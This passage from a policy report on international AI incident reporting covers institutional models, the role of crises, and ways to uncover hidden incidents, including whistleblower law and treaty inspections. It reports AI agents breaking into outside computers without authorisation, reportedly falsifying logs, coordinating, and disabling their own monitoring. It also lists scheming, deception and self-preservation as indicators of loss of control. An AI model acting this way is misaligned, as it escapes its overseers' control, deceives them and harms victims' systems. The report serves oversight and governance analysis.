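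Some specialists think nuclear institutions are the wrong model for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces, so inspectors can catch a government that cheats. AI, by contrast, is mostly software, which people can copy and use almost anywhere. Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence, or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards and regularly revises its radio rules.

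Afina and Lewis are right that a receiving body couldn't rely on physical traces to notice a missing report. Scher and colleagues offer a partial reply. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium. But an inspector who knew where every chip was wouldn't know that an agent had escaped, and the agent might also be running on ordinary rented servers.

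Their argument is weaker against a body that receives voluntary or compulsory notices. A government can use a common form, a duty officer and confidentiality rules even if its accident leaves no physical trace, such as radioactive dust. Their preferred alternatives are also poorly suited to urgent warnings. The UN's existing scientific panel on AI assesses research, and no government has to report incidents to it. Governments revise the international radio rules every three or four years, and a threshold for AI incidents set on that schedule could be out of date long before the next revision.

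Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that many of the gravest concerns about AI were hypothetical and distracted people from existing harms. AI agents have since broken into outside computers without their developers' permission. These incidents don't prove that AI threatens humanity's survival, but an international body could already do useful work on far less serious accidents.

### Whether governments need a disaster first

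Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction hurts governments and companies too much to ignore. They think a crisis could briefly make cooperation possible, though they don't want one. They point to Chernobyl, which led to new nuclear treaties, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher rules for banks.

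The Option Space calls such an event a "warning shot", meaning one that makes an extreme future risk seem real without being a global catastrophe. It finds that warning shots lead to international agreements more often when five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to Chernobyl and to AI in late 2026; the AI assessment is this report's own.

| Condition | Chernobyl in 1986 | AI in late 2026 |
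|---|---|---|
| A trusted body already exists | Yes, the IAEA | No body has both the technical staff and the diplomatic standing |
| The cause is clear | Yes, a Soviet reactor | Sometimes, once a company has searched its logs |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes, across much of Europe | Yes, but the known harm is small |
| Governments' interests align | Mostly, helped by the new Soviet policy of openness | Only on narrow matters such as the US–China channel |
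| A solution is ready | Yes, in the existing guidelines | Partly, since drafts exist but nobody has agreed on a threshold |

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, but governments signed no new treaty. Almost no radioactivity had escaped, and the United States could correct most of the failures by itself. The institute later became a model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators, founded after Chernobyl. A small accident can therefore lead to useful institutions even if it doesn't immediately bring governments together.

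A very large incident can also lead to little change. The Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it produced only a non-binding action plan, perhaps partly because the notification convention already existed. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the treaty that followed has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The Option Space attributes this poor result partly to the argument over the virus's origin. Governments could argue for just as long about whether an AI agent had acted by accident, especially if one company held the only complete logs.

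The ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for acting before a disaster. Two scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy it, and the industry fought regulation for about ten years. In 1985 researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and supported a ban. The discovery was a measurement of growing danger, much like a capability warning, and it changed policy because the researchers published it.

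Neither study can show that a disaster is necessary for an international agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues examined three crises in detail, and studying only crises won't turn up agreements that governments reached without one. The Option Space mentions two such agreements, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, but suggests that similar foresight would be harder for AI because of competition and distrust. It also describes its conditions as a rough map rather than a way to make predictions.

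The events of 2026 suggest that an incident less severe than Chernobyl can lead to a limited agreement. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel less than eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died. Nothing public shows that the attack caused the agreement, and the channel is still only a plan. A global treaty would be harder, partly because the industry is divided. The Brussels Times notes that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

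Whatever starts the negotiations, governments will do better if they have a draft ready, because a treaty written in the week after a disaster would be more likely to give the international body too much power or none. Chatham House gives the example of a plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. American officials and their partners had prepared a draft years before the politics became favourable, so governments could move relatively quickly when they adopted it in 2016. Officials could do the same for AI by agreeing now on a definition of an incident, a reporting form and secrecy rules, and leaving penalties for later.

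Another weakness of waiting for a disaster is that if the home government classifies the first serious AI accident, other countries will get no warning from it, and the second accident may be worse. This weakness matters more for AI than it did for Chernobyl. Scholefield and colleagues think that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and they want incident reporting partly to supply that evidence.

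## How hidden AI incidents could be discovered

A duty to report AI incidents does little if a government can ignore it unnoticed. In the earlier model of a government's choice, the government does better by reporting an incident only if q, the chance of exposure, is high enough. That chance depends largely on what traces the incident leaves and who can find them.

An agent that enters foreign computers leaves traces on them. An accident inside a data centre, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring for an afternoon, might be visible from outside only as an unusual dip in the site's electricity use. The only trace a dangerous test result leaves outside the building is in the memories of the people who saw it.

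### What victims can see

Hugging Face detected and announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But hundreds of agents took part, which made the attack hard to miss. Services Australia did not notice the quieter Medicare break-in until OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days later.

Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. If Services Australia had deleted its server logs after 60 days, its staff couldn't have checked OpenAI's account against them. An agent may falsify logs, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did in the Hugging Face attack.

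Good logs show when an intruder arrived, which commands it ran and which files it took. They often don't show who sent it, because an AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries. They also can't show whether the agent's developer intended the break-in, so a victim may record an AI accident as an ordinary cyberattack.

A receiving body could learn more by comparing victims' reports. If a hospital in Chile and a tax office in Kenya recorded the same unusual commands on the same night, the body's staff might suspect a single AI agent. They could then question the governments most likely to know about it, provided the body could act on unofficial reports, as the WHO can. A government that had stayed silent would have to admit the incident, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that the victims' logs might later expose.

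### Intelligence and the monitoring of data centres

A foreign intelligence agency can learn of an accident that never reached anybody else's computers, for example by intercepting a worried message between engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on. Scher and colleagues expect large secret projects to attract the attention of a determined intelligence agency. They are less hopeful about detecting small projects that need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, or work inside military facilities.

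An intelligence agency that discovers an accident may not warn anyone, as the CIA's long silence about the Kyshtym disaster shows. Announcing a Chinese AI accident, for example, could reveal that the agency can read Chinese engineers' messages. Most affected states have no comparable agency.

Governments can also watch large computing sites from outside. Scher and colleagues write that a site's power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about its operations. If a laboratory halted a large training run after an accident, the site's power use might suddenly drop. But operators also stop runs for repairs. If a site stopped suddenly 12 times a year for ordinary reasons and once because of an accident, an observer who saw one stop could put the chance of an accident at only about 8 per cent. A drop in electricity use gives very little evidence of its cause, unlike the ruthenium-106 cloud,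 which carried isotopes that pointed to a particular type of reactor fuel.

Cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building would reveal more. Even then, inspectors could verify much more easily whether a developer was training a new model than whether an existing model was doing something dangerous. One reason is that training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. A finished model that escapes its limits might not change the pattern of chip use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors monitor military and intelligence data centres less intrusively, where governments would have the strongest reasons to hide an accident.

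### Warning signs inside a company

Somebody inside the company would know more, if they knew what to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they distinguish an indicator, meaning a sign that would suggest danger, from an indication, meaning evidence that the sign has actually appeared. They propose seven indicators for loss of control:

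- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues an unintended goal while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable people, or coordination with other AI systems to get round human control;
- deception, including leaving out key information;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors;
- acquiring data, permissions or other resources without authorisation;
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation;
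- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use.

They report evidence of all seven, from experiments, academic research and systems in use. They propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

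Two officials could rate the Hugging Face attack differently on this scale. The agents broke into outside computers, coordinated with one another and reportedly falsified logs, so one official could count three indicators and argue for level 4. The other could argue for level 1 because the agents did this during a controlled test, although the victim was a real company.

The levels also depend on people disclosing what they find. If companies and governments hid half of all incidents, the published level could stay at 2 when it should be 3. Some officials might also fail to recognise the signs. The institute ran two simulated AI crises and concluded that the possible consequences of loss of control were not well understood.

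### Outside evaluators

Evaluators working inside AI companies could look for these signs themselves. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the US government place auditors there and give them privileged access to security information. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

An embedded evaluator could learn of a dangerous test result on the same day as the company, which no outside observer can do. But an evaluator may not find an incident that the company has missed. OpenAI missed the Medicare break-in for weeks, and its later search covered about 50 petabytes of records. Two evaluators reading logs by hand would get through almost none of that. They would need the right to run their own automated searches, and access to internal models as well as those the company planned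 to release.

Evaluators who discover an incident may not be free to report it. The home government can classify the findings of evaluators who work for it, and those who work for a private firm may be forbidden to speak by their contract with the AI company. Evaluators should therefore have a separate right to tell a body that receives incident reports that an incident has occurred, even if the technical details stay inside the company.

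Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular government interviews with employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Twenty interviewers who each met five people a week could speak to all of them about once a year. An employee who would never report an incident on their own initiative might mention it in a routine interview.

### How American law protects whistleblowers

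An incident that leaves no outside trace is most likely to be discovered through an employee who decides to speak. Speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

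American law protects private employees mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but a company can build a very dangerous model without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They say it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

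California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who report dangers, but only if the danger reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who had told Australia about the Medicare break-in in August would have been reporting harm far below that threshold. Late amendments also narrowed which workers the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

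Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November.

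In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment seemed the best route to a vote, but by mid-November, after the midterm elections, the defence bill's own future was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The states may not fill the gap either. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

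### When the information is classified

Once officials classify an incident, a whistleblower who discloses it risks prison as well as dismissal. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect someone who gives properly classified information to the press. Under the Espionage Act, the main American law against leaking defence secrets, leakers cannot defend themselves by arguing that the disclosure served the public. Grassley's bill is meant to stop employers from retaliating, and would do little to protect an employee from federal prosecution.

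Officials and contractors can lawfully report a classified concern to an inspector general, a watchdog within the government, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress might then press the White House to warn other countries. But an employee who gave the same information directly to the Australian embassy would probably be committing a crime.

The lawful route can also fail. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and called it an "urgent concern", the legal term for a complaint that must go to Congress. The Justice Department decided that the complaint did not meet the definition, so the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress until late September, after the dispute had become public.

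### Combining the methods in a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and inspections so that one method can cover gaps in another. The treaty is meant to catch governments that break a ban on dangerous AI development, but an incident reporting system could use the same methods.

Under the treaty, governments would monitor one another with satellites and other intelligence tools. They would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide banned activity from it. They would send what they learned to the treaty's Information Consolidation division, which would also accept tips from individuals.

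The treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who reported violations in good faith, along with their families. Confidentiality agreements could not bind them, and governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting. Other countries would offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA's safeguards do not explicitly provide such protection.

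These promises go much further than American law. As written, they would bar the United States from prosecuting an American official who gave classified evidence to an organisation that shares everything with China. It seems unlikely that any administration would accept that. The protection would also cover only reports of treaty violations and of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so somebody who reported another Medicare break-in might not be protected.

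If the evidence suggested a violation, a government could ask the country concerned for an explanation. That country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The treaty's Executive Council could also order a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the government requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 inspections a year.

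The main weakness is that the Executive Council must order each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, as members, could each veto an inspection of their own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, is stronger because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Even so, no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

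The 24-hour wait is also a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Officials at the gate can stop a lorry full of chemicals, but they can't stop an engineer on site from deleting logs. Companies would have to copy their logs automatically to storage they couldn't alter, so that inspectors could read the copies on arrival.

### Governments that never reach a conclusion

If a government has to report an incident only after concluding that it was serious, it can avoid reporting by never reaching that conclusion. Officials can ask for another review or describe the event as a technical anomaly still under study. They don't have to lie or delete anything, and a critic who later finds the file won't see a conclusion that officials ignored.

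In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that governments tell legislators within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would apply once the government had determined internally that a commander was responsible for what the weapon would do, so a government could avoid it by never making that determination. Malik and colleagues admit that this gap "cannot be closed from inside the notification requirement".

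The main proposed remedy is to tie the duty to the authorisation. Somebody has to approve a weapon before using it, so the 72 hours would start whether or not anyone later made a finding. American law already has a similar rule for certain sensitive military operations, mainly missions to kill or capture particular people. Congress must receive written notice of each within 48 hours, whereas it hears about military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings.

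A second remedy comes from Canada, where a committee of parliamentarians can review any national-security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would let a minister postpone the committee's review in the same way, but not postpone the notification.

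The proposal would also let the committee privately question the technical staff who reviewed the weapon. Its proponents argue that officials can easily write a false summary but would struggle to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions. This is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it.

Nobody authorises an accident, so a duty to report AI incidents could instead begin when staff respond to one, for example by halting a training run, cutting off an agent's internet access or opening a security investigation. The EU's ECURIE system for radiological emergencies works in much the same way. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have run from 12 August at the latest, because OpenAI's security team had logged the break-in by then. It would have applied however minor the company thought the break-in was.

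This rule might make an engineer hesitate to shut down an agent, because doing so would mean filing a report. A first notice should therefore be short and carry no penalty. For capability warnings, a developer could report the result of every test on an agreed list, including the reassuring ones. Nobody would need to decide whether a result was serious, and a missing report would be obvious.

Requiring regular signed statements would also make incidents harder to hide. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report incidents affecting the security of their models and recertify the information at least every 90 days. A supplier that hid the theft of a model would have to sign a new false statement every few months. The bill's separate 72-hour deadline is easier to evade because it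 applies only to an "acute national security risk", and someone must decide what counts as one. An international body could ask governments for similar signed statements every quarter, even when they had nothing to report.

### What could stay hidden for months

The table gives rough judgements for a home government that wants to keep a secret under present laws.

| Event | Most likely way for it to come out | Could it stay hidden for months? |
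|---|---|---|
| An agent visibly damages foreign computers | Victims notice | The damage, no. Its cause, possibly. |
| An agent quietly enters foreign computers | Somebody searches old logs | Yes, as in the Medicare case |
| An accident inside a commercial data centre | Staff talk, or a foreign agency finds out | Probably |
| An accident inside a military data centre | A leak or foreign spying | Yes, perhaps for years |
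| A dangerous test result for a model due for release | The company publishes it, or outsiders test the model | Often until release |
| A dangerous test result for a secret internal model | An employee speaks | Yes |

If an incident leaves no outside traces, its discovery depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider in any month, independently of the others. A secret shared by ten people then has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting six months, and one shared by fifty has about a 5 per cent chance. If fear of prosecution reduced the monthly risk to 0.1 per cent per person, the chances would rise to 94 and 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why classification could be so effective at hiding a test result that only a small team has seen.

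Other countries may eventually learn of a dangerous ability when another developer's model gains it too. If that took six months, hospitals abroad would lose six months they could have used to disconnect their machines from the internet.
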